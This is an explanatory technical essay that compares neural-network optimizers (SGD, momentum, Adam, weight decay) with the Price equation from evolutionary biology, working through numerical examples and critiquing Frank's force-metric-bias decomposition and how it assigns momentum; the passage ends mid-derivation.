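# Writing momentum, adaptive optimizers and regularization as terms of a selection equation

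## What optimizers do and what the Price equation says

An optimizer is the rule that changes a neural network's parameters at each small step of training. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Steven Frank (2025) argued that the two share one form, in which a force pushes toward better performance, a metric rescales that push, a bias adds change from other causes, and noise adds random scatter. Judging that claim requires the usual update rules, the Price equation, and Frank's way of matching them.

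### One training step

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and $\theta$ stands for the whole list of them. For any setting of $\theta$, the network makes predictions on the training data, and the loss is a single number that measures how wrong those predictions are. The gradient is the list of the loss's partial derivatives, one per parameter. Each derivative measures how fast the loss changes when its parameter moves a little and the others stay fixed. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.

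Machine learning papers minimize loss, but the formulas below follow Frank and biologists in maximizing fitness. Here that means maximizing performance $U$, the negative of the loss, and $g_t$ is the gradient of $U$ at step $t$. The minus sign in front of the gradient in machine learning papers therefore becomes a plus, while the minus sign in front of weight decay stays, because decay pulls toward zero under either convention. Second derivatives of $U$ are negative near a peak, so the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) needs its sign changed to measure curvature.

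Computing the gradient over all the training data for every step would cost far too much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it instead from a small random sample, the mini-batch:

$$\Delta\theta_t = \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change in the parameters and $\eta$ is the learning rate (step size). From this point on, $g_t$ is the mini-batch estimate, so it equals the true gradient plus sampling error. A mini-batch is small only relative to the full training data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained on 45 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of 100.6 million, which works out at roughly 447,000 updates.

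### What momentum, Adam and weight decay add

SGD does badly when performance is much steeper in some directions than in others. Take two parameters and $U = -\tfrac{1}{2}(100\,\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2)$, with its peak at zero. Each step multiplies $\theta_1$ by $1 - 100\eta$, so any $\eta$ above 0.02 makes $\theta_1$ overshoot the peak by more each time. Each step multiplies $\theta_2$ by $1 - \eta$, so with $\eta$ below 0.02, $\theta_2$ needs more than two hundred steps to cover 99% of its distance to the peak. The textbook D2L compares such a surface to a narrow canyon.

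Momentum, which Polyak proposed in 1964, replaces the current gradient with a decaying average of past ones:

$$\Delta\theta_t = \eta\, m_t, \qquad m_t = (1-u)\,g_t + u\,m_{t-1}$$

The factor $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. Successive gradients tend to flip sign across the canyon and cancel in the average, while those along the canyon tend to keep the same sign and don't cancel. This makes larger step sizes safe. In the example above, $u = 0.9$ raises the upper limit on $\eta$ from 0.02 to 0.38. Averaging doesn't lengthen a step taken along a constant gradient, since the average of equal gradients is the same gradient. It also smooths out some of the mini-batch error. The online essay *Why Momentum Really Works* repeats the popular comparison of plain gradient descent to a man walking downhill and momentum to a heavy ball rolling down, and adds that momentum creates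 its own oscillations.

A single $\eta$ still has to suit every parameter. If one parameter's gradient sits around 10 and another's around 0.001, SGD moves the first ten thousand times as far as the second. Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been:

$$\Delta\theta_t = \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + c}, \qquad v_t = (1-s)\,g_t^2 + s\,v_{t-1}$$

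All operations apply to each parameter separately, $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction that matters early in training. (Kingma and Ba write $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for the decay rates $u$ and $s$, but Frank uses $\beta$ for something else.) If all the gradients are multiplied by a thousand, the factor cancels, so both parameters in the example now move about $\eta$ per step. Kingma and Ba wanted to combine the strengths of two earlier methods: AdaGrad, which handles parameters that rarely receive a gradient, and RMSProp, which handles a target that shifts during training. They also wanted to keep computation and memory use low. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, whereas Adam stores two extra numbers per parameter.

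Weight decay addresses a different worry, which is that parameters grow large and the network fits accidents of its training data. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) gives the same two reasons, weight growth and overfitting, for penalizing large weights. Whatever the rest of the update is, weight decay subtracts a small fraction of each parameter:

$$\Delta\theta_t = (\text{any update above}) - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

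*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) traces weight decay to a 1988 paper by Hanson and Pratt. Under SGD, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to the loss. This equivalence fails under Adam, which would rescale the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore kept the decay outside the rescaling and called the result AdamW.

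AdamW is still in use, but for a shrinking share of the parameters in some models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, tunes weight decay through AdamW's averaging timescale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains most parameters with Muon, a newer optimizer that updates whole weight matrices at once, and keeps AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head and the normalization weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also replaces AdamW with another rule for the embeddings and the head. Muon does not use Adam's way of scaling updates, but it keeps momentum (0.95 in both DeepSeek models) and weight decay (0.1). A general account of optimizers limited to Adam would not cover how most of the parameters in the DeepSeek models are trained.

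### The Price equation

George R. Price (1922–1975) was a chemist on the Manhattan Project, a science journalist and a computer developer at IBM before he turned to evolutionary theory in London (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*).

His equation splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One part arises because some individuals leave more offspring than others. The other arises because offspring differ from their parents. In symbols:

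$$\Delta\bar\theta = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the trait, the bar marks its average over the population, and $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between a parent and its offspring. Relative fitness $w$ is the share of the new generation that descends from an individual, divided by that individual's share of the old one, so its average is 1. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

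For example, suppose three birds have beaks of 10, 12 and 14 mm and relative fitnesses of 0, 1 and 2, and, for simplicity, each chick has one parent. The covariance of fitness and beak length is 1.33 mm. If every chick grows a beak half a millimetre shorter than its parent's, the second term is −0.5 mm, and the average beak length rises by 0.83 mm, from 12 to 12.83 mm. Averaging the chicks' beaks directly gives the same answer, since a third of them measure 11.5 mm and two thirds measure 13.5 mm.

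The two answers had to agree because the Price equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Some critics call it empty for this reason.

The rearrangement is not specific to genes. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* lists earlier proposals to split change in this way for culture, neural plasticity and learning by reward. In *The Price equation program*, Frank (2018) suggested that the equation expresses a structure common to natural selection, Bayesian updating, thermodynamics and mechanics. His 2025 paper applies that program to machine learning optimizers.

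### Frank's four terms

Frank, who works in the department of ecology and evolutionary biology at the University of California, Irvine, writes the change in the parameters as

$$\Delta\theta = M f + b + \xi, \qquad b = C\beta + \gamma$$

He calls this the force-metric-bias (FMB) law, though he also writes that it is "not an empirical hypothesis". No measurement could contradict the formula, so "decomposition" is a safer word than "law".

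The birds fit it without strain. Their beak lengths have a variance of 2.67, which is the metric $M$. The regression slope of fitness on beak length is 0.5 per millimetre, which is the force $f$, and the product of the two is the 1.33 mm from before. The half millimetre that every chick loses is the bias. It has nothing to do with which parents did well, so all of it belongs in $\gamma$. Had the chicks of the fitter birds shrunk less than the others, some of the bias would have gone into $C\beta$, the part associated with performance. ($C$ is the covariance matrix of the parent-to-offspring changes, and $\beta$ is the slope of fitness on those changes.)

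| Term | In a population | In an optimizer, as Frank matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Force, $f$ | Regression slope of relative fitness on the traits | Gradient of performance, $g_t$ |
| Metric, $M$ | Covariance matrix of the traits | The scaling of the step: $\eta$ alone for SGD, $\eta/(\sqrt{v_t}+c)$ for Adam |
| Bias, $b = C\beta + \gamma$ | Average change from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness | Momentum and weight decay |
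| Noise, $\xi$ | Random change with mean zero | Error in the gradient from using a mini-batch |

The first three rows come from the Price equation's two terms. For the noise row, Frank adds $\xi$ in a separate step rather than deriving it from the equation.

The middle and right-hand columns also describe different kinds of object. A population has many values of each trait at once, and its covariance matrix records how they vary. A network in training has only one value of each parameter at a time, which changes when the optimizer takes a step. In biology the metric comes from the population, whereas in machine learning the designer chooses it. Frank recognizes this difference, and the right-hand column depends on his argument that, once the terms are in place, the update can be computed from their values without a population behind them.

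### Three meanings of "bias"

The word will cause trouble unless its uses stay apart.

Frank's bias term $b$ is a systematic change in the parameters that the current force doesn't produce. Weight decay is a simple example, since it shrinks a parameter whether or not doing so improves performance on the current mini-batch.

Adam's "bias correction" adjusts two statistical estimates, the running averages $m_t$ and $v_t$, which start at zero and so are too small in the first steps. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) works through the simplest case, a constant gradient. After $t$ steps, $m_t$ has reached only the fraction $1-u^t$ of its true value, and $v_t$ only $1-s^t$. Kingma and Ba divide by these fractions, and the hats in Adam's formula mark the corrected averages. With their default settings of $u=0.9$ and $s=0.999$, the first step would be about three times too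 long without the correction, because the denominator starts much further below its true value than the numerator. The correction fades as training goes on, and Frank omits it from his version of Adam.

The technical literature uses "implicit bias" for an optimizer's tendency to reach a particular solution among many equally good ones. "Solution preference" is a better name. Suppose the loss is $(2\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 5)^2$, which is zero at every point on a line. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves twice as far in $\theta_1$ as in $\theta_2$ and ends at (2, 1). Adam evens out the two step sizes and heads for (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit the training data perfectly but would give different predictions on new data. Plain gradient descent has no bias term in Frank's sense, but it does have a solution preference, which in this example changes with the metric.

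### What the decomposition would have to show

Frank concludes that his formula offers a principled foundation for understanding existing learning algorithms and designing new ones. Whether it does depends on the answers to two questions.

Any sum can be split into four parts, so the table is useful only if there are reasons to put each piece of an optimizer in one row and not another. Frank's own treatment of momentum shows that the placement can be hard to justify. He puts momentum under $\gamma$ in Polyak's method and under $C\beta$ in Adam, though both methods keep the same running average of past gradients.

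The update rule already fixes every step, so anyone with the rule, the data and the starting point can simply run it. To add anything about the trained network, the decomposition would have to give a prediction, in advance and capable of failing, about where training ends up, such as which of those zero-loss points an optimizer will reach.

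## Deriving force, metric and bias from a population, then applying them to one network

Three variants are enough to work through each step of Frank's derivation with numbers. In the population below, variants with larger trait values leave more offspring, but each offspring's trait value is 10% smaller than its parent's.

| Trait | Frequency | Relative fitness | Share of next generation | Offspring trait |
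|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 3/8 | 2.7 |

The average trait starts at 2. Weighting the offspring traits by their shares gives a new average of 2.025, so the terms of the decomposition have to add up to 0.025.

### Selection becomes metric times force

The selection term of the Price equation is the covariance of relative fitness and trait. Frank rewrites it by fitting a straight line to fitness, as in any least-squares regression:

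$$w_i = f\,\theta_i + \zeta_i$$

The slope of the line is $f$, and $\zeta_i$ is everything else, including the intercept. Least squares always leaves $\zeta$ uncorrelated with the trait, so it drops out of the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) = \mathrm{Cov}(f\theta + \zeta,\ \theta) = f\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

In the example the variance is 0.5 and fitness rises by 0.5 per unit of trait, so selection alone raises the average by 0.25.

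The result is exact even when a straight line fits fitness badly. Suppose the three fitnesses were 0.5, 1.25 and 1. The fitted slope is then 0.25, and multiplying it by the variance gives 0.125, which is exactly how far selection would move the average trait. But fitness rises by 0.75 between traits 1 and 2 and falls by 0.25 between traits 2 and 3. The fitted slope summarizes the whole population rather than describing how fitness changes at a particular trait value. This difference will matter when we replace the regression slope with a gradient.

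With several traits, $M$ is their covariance matrix and $f$ lists the partial slopes, each of which measures how fitness varies with one trait while the others stay fixed. Biologists know the product $Mf$ as the Lande equation. The off-diagonal entries of $M$ do real work in it. Suppose beak length has a variance of 2, beak depth has a variance of 1, their covariance is 1, and only length affects fitness, with a slope of 0.5:

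$$Mf = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Beaks get deeper as well as longer, although depth makes no difference to survival, because long beaks tend to be deep.

Lande's own version counts only the variation that parents pass on. If half of the variance in the three-variant population came from diet, offspring would on average fall halfway back towards 2 (ignoring the 10% shrinkage). Lande's matrix would then be 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the predicted change would be 0.125. In Frank's version, $M$ stays at 0.5 and selection still contributes 0.25, but the bias term contributes −0.125, so the total change is the same.

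### Transmission becomes bias

The Price equation's other term, $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$, covers differences between parents and offspring. Since average relative fitness is 1, it splits into a covariance and a plain average:

$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta) = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\Delta\theta) + \mathrm{E}(\Delta\theta)$$

Frank calls the plain average $\gamma$. He treats the covariance as before, but regresses fitness on the trait *changes*. The slope of that regression is $\beta$ and the variance of the changes is $C$, which gives $b = C\beta + \gamma$.

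In the example the three changes are −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Their average is −0.2, so $\gamma = -0.2$. Their variance is 0.005, and fitness falls by 5 for each unit of increase in $\Delta\theta$, so $C\beta = 0.005 \times (-5) = -0.025$. Adding everything up:

$$\underbrace{0.25}_{Mf} \; + \; \underbrace{(-0.025)}_{C\beta} \; + \; \underbrace{(-0.2)}_{\gamma} \; = \; 0.025$$

This is the change that the table gave directly.

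A slope of −5 looks like fierce selection in favour of shrinking. There is none. Fitter parents simply had larger traits, and 10% of a larger trait is a larger loss. $C\beta$ therefore picks up an association between performance and change, whatever the reason for it, and a nonzero $C\beta$ is no evidence that performance caused the change or the other way round. (Shrinkage of this kind is the population's counterpart of weight decay.)

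The example has no noise term, and it couldn't have one, because Frank defines $w$ by the frequencies that actually result. If lightning kills the best-adapted bird before it breeds, its relative fitness is zero and the loss counts as selection, so $Mf$ already includes the effects of luck. A separate noise term $\xi$ makes sense only if $w$ means *expected* fitness and $\xi$ covers chance departures from it, but Frank adds $\xi$ without redefining $w$.

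### Shrinking the population to a point

A network in training has one value for each parameter, so Frank lets the population narrow around its average. The regression slopes then become gradients.

That part of the argument works, because the regression slope approaches the gradient at the population's centre as the population narrows. For example, if relative fitness is $1 + \theta^3$ and the population is bell-shaped (Gaussian) and centred on zero, the gradient there is zero and the slope is three times the population's variance. The slope is 0.03 when the variance is 0.01, and 0.0003 when the variance is 0.0001.

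Fitness can't be negative, but a network's performance, defined as the negative of its loss, usually is. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) therefore treats performance, $U$, as the *logarithm* of fitness, so that fitness is $e^U$. A narrow population then climbs the gradient of $U$. Adding a constant to the loss multiplies every variant's fitness by the same factor, which leaves selection unchanged, as it should.

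The metric, here the variance of the trait, causes a problem when the derivation is applied to one network. If the three variants' traits are 0.1 apart instead of 1, their variance falls from 0.5 to 0.005. With the slope still at 0.5, selection then moves the average by 0.0025 instead of 0.25. If the variants are identical, the variance is zero and selection doesn't move the average at all. A single network also has no variance, so the derivation, taken literally, implies that it never learns.

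Frank avoids this by letting the covariance matrices be "replaced by other aspects of geometric curvature" in the limit. The limit produces the gradient but not the new metric, which the designer of the optimizer still has to choose.

Could one keep the population and just make it narrow without shrinking it to nothing? Only to a degree, because the two requirements conflict. The population has to be narrow for the regression slope to match the gradient, and it has to be wide for selection to move it. The canyon example from the previous section shows how quickly the match fails. Along its steep direction, performance is $-\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$ with a curvature $h$ of 100. For a Gaussian population with average $m$ and variance $V$, Grimmer's update formula gives a new average of

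$$\frac{m}{1 + hV}$$

whereas a gradient step with $\eta = V$ gives $m(1 - hV)$. Starting one unit from the peak:

| $V$ or $\eta$ | New position of the population's average | New position after a gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.33 | −1 |
| 0.03 | 0.25 | −2 |

At a variance of 0.0001, the gradient step and the population's move agree. At 0.01, the gradient step lands exactly on the peak, while the population covers half the distance. Above 0.02, gradient descent diverges, but no population overshoots this peak, however wide it is. The formula $Mf$ still holds for wide populations if $f$ is the regression slope, which is flatter than the gradient by a factor of $1 + hV$, but it fails if $f$ is the gradient.

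Grimmer therefore requires variance times curvature to be much less than 1 before treating a gradient step as a population's step. In his benchmark he keeps the product at about 0.01. Plain gradient descent only needs the product to be below 2, so training works over a wide range of learning rates at which the population interpretation is wrong by a large margin.

### Frank's defence and its limits

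Frank's answer to the vanishing covariance is that "a covariance matrix is just a metric matrix". The update depends only on $M$, $f$, $C$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the noise. These are sufficient statistics for the update, so anyone who knows them can compute the change in the average, and further information about the frequencies of the variants doesn't change the result. It shouldn't matter, then, whether a population produced them or a programmer typed them in.

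This is correct as a claim about arithmetic, and Frank could have made it a little stronger. Every positive definite matrix is the covariance matrix of *some* population, so every optimizer with a positive definite metric fits the form.

But the terms are sufficient for only one update. Suppose that in a second population, two thirds have a trait of 1.5 and a relative fitness of 0.75, one third have a trait of 3 and a relative fitness of 1.5, and offspring again shrink by 10%. The average (2), variance (0.5), slope (0.5) and bias terms (−0.025 and −0.2) are the same as in the three-variant population, so both averages move to 2.025. However, the next generation has a variance of 0.354 in the three-variant population and 0.456 in the second. If the slope of fitness stays at 0.5, selection then moves the first average by 0.18 and the second by 0.23. This difference can't be calculated from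 the terms of the first update, because it depends on how skewed the original distribution was.

So a population's own dynamics determine its next metric, whereas an optimizer's designer has to supply the rule. The difference appears even in the simplest case, a constant learning rate. Near a peak, selection reduces variance. Without mutation, according to a formula in Grimmer, the reciprocal of the variance grows by the curvature in each generation. A population with a variance of 0.001 in the canyon's steep direction loses half of it in ten generations, and its steps shrink accordingly. SGD with $\eta = 0.001$ keeps that learning rate unless the designer schedules a decrease.

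Frank writes that the way an algorithm chooses its metric is a primary distinction between algorithms. That is reasonable, but his derivation leaves that choice open. It gives no reason to prefer Adam's scaling to a constant, or to any other positive definite matrix. Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, has the same complaint. He accepts that Frank's unification is genuine but calls it "taxonomic rather than generative" because it sorts the parts of an optimizer without showing which evolutionary process, if any, would produce them.

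### Keeping a population behind the metric

Grimmer instead derives the metric from a population and keeps the population throughout. The population reproduces asexually and mutates at random with variance $\mu^2$ in every direction, and each individual's fitness doesn't depend on which others are present.

A population that starts from a single individual has no variation, so selection doesn't move its average in the first generation. Mutation then spreads the offspring out, and in the next generation the average moves by $\mu^2$ times the gradient. Further rounds of mutation raise that factor to $2\mu^2$, then $3\mu^2$. The variance acts as the learning rate, and it keeps growing until the population is too spread out for the gradient to describe the slope across it.

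To stop this, Grimmer follows only part of the population. Any Gaussian population divides into narrower Gaussian groups whose averages scatter, and the scatter accounts for exactly the variance that the groups lack. A population with a variance of 0.5, for example, divides into groups with a variance of 0.3 whose averages have a variance of 0.2. Picking one group at random and following its descendants keeps the variance down. It also shifts the average by a random amount, because the chosen group is rarely in the middle. Grimmer identifies this shift with genetic drift, the biologists' name for random change in a population. Its covariance $W$ follows from the bookkeeping:

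$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1} - V_g)$$

Here $V_g$ is the variance of the tracked group in generation $g$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. (This is the version for variances that are small relative to the curvature.)

If $\mu^2$ is 0.0001, the equation requires noise with a variance of 0.0001 per step to keep the learning rate constant at 0.01. Cutting the rate to 0.009 in a single step requires a variance of 0.0011, eleven times as much, because the tracked group has to become narrower. A variance can't be negative, so the learning rate can rise by at most 0.0001 per step. Warming it up from zero to 0.01, a common practice at the start of training, would take at least a hundred steps.

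The metric is still a choice in Grimmer's account. He stresses that the groups are bookkeeping and that the total population evolves in the same way however one divides it. But choosing the sequence of metrics also fixes the noise, whereas Frank's form allows any metric with any noise.

People who want to simulate evolution faithfully must meet this constraint, but someone training a network has no reason to. SGD with a decaying learning rate and no added drift violates it without ill effect. Grimmer doesn't claim otherwise. He presents the work as a way to certify optimizers as simulations of evolution, and he claims only the noise relation as new for optimizers that already fit.

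### From Newton's method to CMA-ES

Frank groups algorithms by the source of the information used to choose the metric. Some use a single parameter vector, some use many vectors at once, and some use the vectors they have passed through over time.

Newton's method is at the local end. Its force is the gradient at the current point and its metric is the inverse curvature at the same point. In the canyon, the inverse curvature is 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one, and a single Newton step reaches the peak from anywhere. (Why inverse curvature makes a good metric is a matter for the discussion of adaptive step sizes.)

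Natural selection and the optimizer CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) are at the other end. CMA-ES draws a cloud of candidate parameter vectors from a Gaussian distribution and ranks them by performance. It then moves the centre of the cloud towards the better candidates and stretches the cloud along directions in which recent moves have succeeded. It never computes a gradient. The population reading ought to fit best here, because the population is real and the covariance matrix describes actual variation among candidates. Even so, Grimmer doesn't accept CMA-ES as a faithful model of evolution as it stands, since mutation in nature doesn't favour directions that worked before. CMA-ES also demands a lot of memory and computation, since the full covariance matrix has as many entries as the Hessian.

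The two ends are closer than the arrangement suggests. For a Gaussian population on a curved peak, the exact update in Grimmer's paper is

$$\Delta\bar\theta = (V^{-1} - H)^{-1}\,\nabla U$$

where $H$, the Hessian of $U$, is negative at a peak. This is Newton's method with damping, a standard safeguard against overlong steps, and the inverse of the population's variance provides the damping. A narrow population takes small gradient steps. A very wide one takes nearly the full Newton step, provided that the peak keeps the same shape across the whole population. So selection can make use of curvature without any individual having measured it.

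Frank places Amari's natural gradient between the two ends, because it combines the gradient at one point with a metric based on a whole probability distribution. He also places SGD and Adam there, though the idea of a population applies more loosely to them.

Frank calls SGD a "quasi-population method" because it averages gradients over a batch of training examples. The batch is a population of examples, but every gradient in it is computed at the same parameter vector, so the covariance of the parameters is still zero. Sampling more examples improves the estimate of the force but contributes nothing to the metric.

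For Adam, Frank uses a population spread over time instead of space. This population is the sequence of parameter vectors that the network passes through during training, and Adam builds its running averages from it. Frank claims only that the resulting metric captures some of what a population spread over space would provide.

Even that modest version has a problem, because Adam's metric can be very different from the covariance of the points visited. If the two parameters from earlier have constant gradients of 10 and 0.001, Adam moves both by about $\eta$ per step, so their past values are equally spread out. A metric equal to the covariance of that history would scale them equally, but Adam's scaling for the second parameter is ten thousand times its scaling for the first. Adam's scaling does depend on its past, but through the sizes of gradients rather than the spread of positions.

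### Starting from mutation

One can compare selection with SGD either by starting from the Price equation or by finding when a simple model of mutation and selection moves like SGD.

Let a single parent produce an exact copy of itself and a mutant, of which one survives. The mutant's chance of surviving depends on how much its fitness score exceeds the parent's, say through the logistic function

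$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,\Delta U}}$$

where $\Delta U$ is the difference in score and $k$ is the strength of selection. Take one parameter, mutations of +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, a slope of 2 and $k = 10$. The uphill mutant survives 55% of the time and the downhill mutant 45%. On average the lineage moves uphill by 0.0005 per generation. For small mutations the general result is

$$\mathrm{E}(\Delta\theta) = \tfrac{k}{4}\,\sigma^2\,\nabla U$$

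with $\sigma^2$ as the variance of the mutations along each parameter. The average step points along the gradient, although nothing in the process computes one.

This argument rests on six conditions:

- The fitness score is a fixed function of the genome.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers of fixed length.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are vanishingly small.
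- The population never exceeds two.
- Individuals don't exchange or recombine genes.

Real natural selection doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. The last two can be replaced by assuming a large population that mixes its genes thoroughly, as long as every mutation eventually either spreads to everyone or disappears, and no mutation affects another's chances. That is closer to how sexual species evolve, but it rules out one species splitting into two. A fixed fitness score is harder to give up, because in nature an organism's success depends on its competitors, and selection can then cycle or settle on a stable mixture of types.

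Relaxing the condition on direction introduces a metric, even though the lineage consists of one survivor at a time. If mutations vary more in some directions than in others, or if mutations of different parameters are correlated, their covariance matrix replaces $\sigma^2$ and multiplies the gradient.

The Price equation gives the average uphill move as the variance of the population times the slope of relative fitness. For a moment in each generation the population has two members, the parent's copy and the mutant. In the numerical example they are 0.01 apart, so their variance is 0.000025. The slope between them is about 20, which gives an average uphill move of 0.0005. The covariance doesn't vanish for a lineage of one because selection always has a second variant to compare. SGD has no second variant, so it gets the slope by differentiation, and its learning rate has to come from something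 other than the variance of a pair.

One objection to calling this an equivalence is that step size scales differently with slope. In SGD the learning rate doesn't depend on the gradient, so a slope a hundred times steeper produces a step a hundred times longer. In the example, raising the slope from 2 to 200 lengthens the average move only tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005, because the uphill mutant becomes almost certain to survive. Making the slope steeper still would add almost nothing.

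A defender of the equivalence can reply that practical training often changes the step size, through schedules or rules like Adam's, so a method whose step depends on the gradient still counts as a variant of SGD. This reply is enough to support the claim that selection on average moves uphill on a fixed landscape, but it makes the equivalence too broad for comparing optimizers. Almost any method that relies on first derivatives would then count as the same, and the comparison would miss the differences between SGD and Adam that matter to people training networks.

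The logistic rule allows a more direct answer to the objection. Its effective learning rate is nearly constant as long as $k\,\Delta U$ stays close to zero, which small enough mutations guarantee wherever the slope is bounded. Smaller mutations don't have this effect under a rule that always keeps the better of the two variants. With mutations of ±0.01, that rule moves the lineage by 0.005 per generation on average, whether the slope is 2 or 0.002.

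Another objection is that the mutation model can match SGD's average step but not the noise around it. Suppose two parameters have a true gradient of zero, but each training example pushes both up or both down by the same amount. SGD then always moves the two together, but in the mutation model they move independently, because mutations have no preferred direction and the fitness score is flat in both parameters.

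Letting the environment vary can fix this. If each generation faces its own sample of conditions, as each training step has its own mini-batch, then in any one generation fitness does slope along the shared direction, and the two parameters tend to move together. Grimmer's model includes such environments, which are the source of its stochastic gradients. However, the model then no longer meets the first of the six conditions, because the fitness score is not a fixed function of the genome.

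## Assigning momentum

Momentum mixes the current gradient with older ones, so writing it as $Mf + b$ requires deciding whether the older gradients still count as force. Frank decides this differently for Polyak's method than for Adam.

### Polyak's method: momentum as bias

Polyak's step has a new part and an old part:

$$\Delta\theta_t = \underbrace{\eta(1-u)\,g_t}_{Mf} \; + \; \underbrace{\eta u\, m_{t-1}}_{\gamma}$$

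Here $m_{t-1}$ is the running average before the current step. Frank takes the current gradient as the force and $\eta(1-u)$, which is the same for every parameter, as the metric. He treats everything else as bias, puts all of it in $\gamma$, and sets $C\beta$ to zero because he considers this bias "not associated with performance".

With $\eta = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and a single parameter whose gradient stays at 1, the running average settles at 1 and the step at 0.1. Of that step, 0.01 counts as force and 0.09 as bias, although all of it came from the gradient. Each gradient adds 0.01 to the step for which the optimizer computes it, and this part counts as force. It then adds 0.009 to the next step, 0.0081 to the one after, and so on, up to a total of 0.1, and these later additions count as bias.

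The split does track a real difference, which matters when the gradient changes:

| Situation | Force part | Bias part | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steady at 1 | +0.01 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| First step after it drops to 0 | 0 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| First step after it flips to −1 | −0.01 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Seventh step after it flips to −1 | −0.010 | +0.006 | −0.004 |

After the flip, the parameter keeps moving the wrong way for six steps and covers another 0.24 before it reverses, even though the force part has the right sign throughout. If the gradient drops to zero instead, the parameter coasts for another 0.9 in total.

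The Price equation gives some support for choosing $\gamma$. If every member of a population moved by the same amount $\eta u\,m_{t-1}$, that change couldn't covary with fitness, just as the half millimetre that every chick lost couldn't. The bias has no association with performance in this narrow sense, but it clearly has one in the ordinary sense, since on the steady slope the 0.09 of bias raises performance by 0.09, nine tenths of the improvement from the whole step. Frank also writes that past movement carries information about the performance surface beyond what the current gradient provides, which is hard to reconcile with the label.

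### Adam: the same average in a different place

For Adam, Frank again takes $g_t$ as the force, with $M = \eta/(\sqrt{v_t}+c)$ as the metric. But now he sets $\gamma$ to zero and puts momentum in the other half of the bias term:

$$C = M, \qquad \beta = \frac{u}{1-u}\,m_{t-1}$$

These terms add up to Adam's step divided by $1-u$, which is ten times too long when $u = 0.9$. Frank acknowledges this factor and claims only that the sum is proportional to Adam's step. The factor arises because he includes $1-u$ in the metric for Polyak's method and leaves it out for Adam.

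The value of $\beta$ is a bigger problem. In the population derivation, $\beta$ was the slope of fitness on the changes between parents and offspring. For a single network, Frank defines it as the gradient of performance with respect to the bias vector. A small extra shift in the parameters changes performance at a rate given by the current gradient, so $\beta$ should be $g_t$. On the steady slope, $g_t$ is 1, but Frank's formula gives 9. On the first step after the flip, $g_t$ is −1 and Frank's $\beta$ is still +9. He chose $\beta$ to make the sum proportional to Adam's step, and it does not measure how performance depends on the change.

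A limiting case shows the inconsistency. When the constant $c$ in Adam's denominator is very large compared with the gradients, $\sqrt{v_t}+c$ is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam becomes Polyak's method with a learning rate of $\eta/c$. The running average of gradients works the same way in both methods, yet Frank assigns it to $C\beta$ in Adam and to $\gamma$ in Polyak's method.

This matters because Frank offers the decomposition as a way to compare algorithms. Polyak's method and Adam don't differ in whether their momentum is associated with performance, but his assignments imply that they do. And no one could test a claim such as "optimizers with performance-related bias train faster", because Adam could go in either group.

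The repair is simple. Momentum can go in $\gamma$ for both methods, with the factor $1-u$ restored to Adam's metric:

$$M = \frac{\eta(1-u)}{\sqrt{v_t}+c}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\eta u\,m_{t-1}}{\sqrt{v_t}+c}, \qquad C\beta = 0$$

This reproduces Adam's step exactly, apart from the early correction that Frank also omits.

### A force with memory, or a state with velocity

Another option is to call the whole running average the force, with $f = m_t$, $M = \eta$ and no bias. All of the 0.1 then counts as force, but the force may no longer point in a direction that improves performance. When $f$ is the current gradient and $M$ is positive definite, a small enough step $Mf$ always raises performance, by approximately $f^\top M f$. On the first step after the flip, however, the running average is +0.8 while the slope is −1, so the step lowers performance by 0.08.

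It is also possible to keep the current gradient as the force and enlarge the state. As Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, point out, the method has no memory if one tracks the parameters and the running average together. The running average then plays the part of a velocity, and one step changes both:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta(1-u)\,g + \eta u\,m, \qquad \Delta m = (1-u)\,g - (1-u)\,m$$

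where $m$ is the velocity before the step. Performance doesn't depend on $m$, so the force on it is zero, yet the gradient changes it. The off-diagonal entries of the metric take care of this, as they did when beaks got deeper because selection favoured longer ones. With the numbers above:

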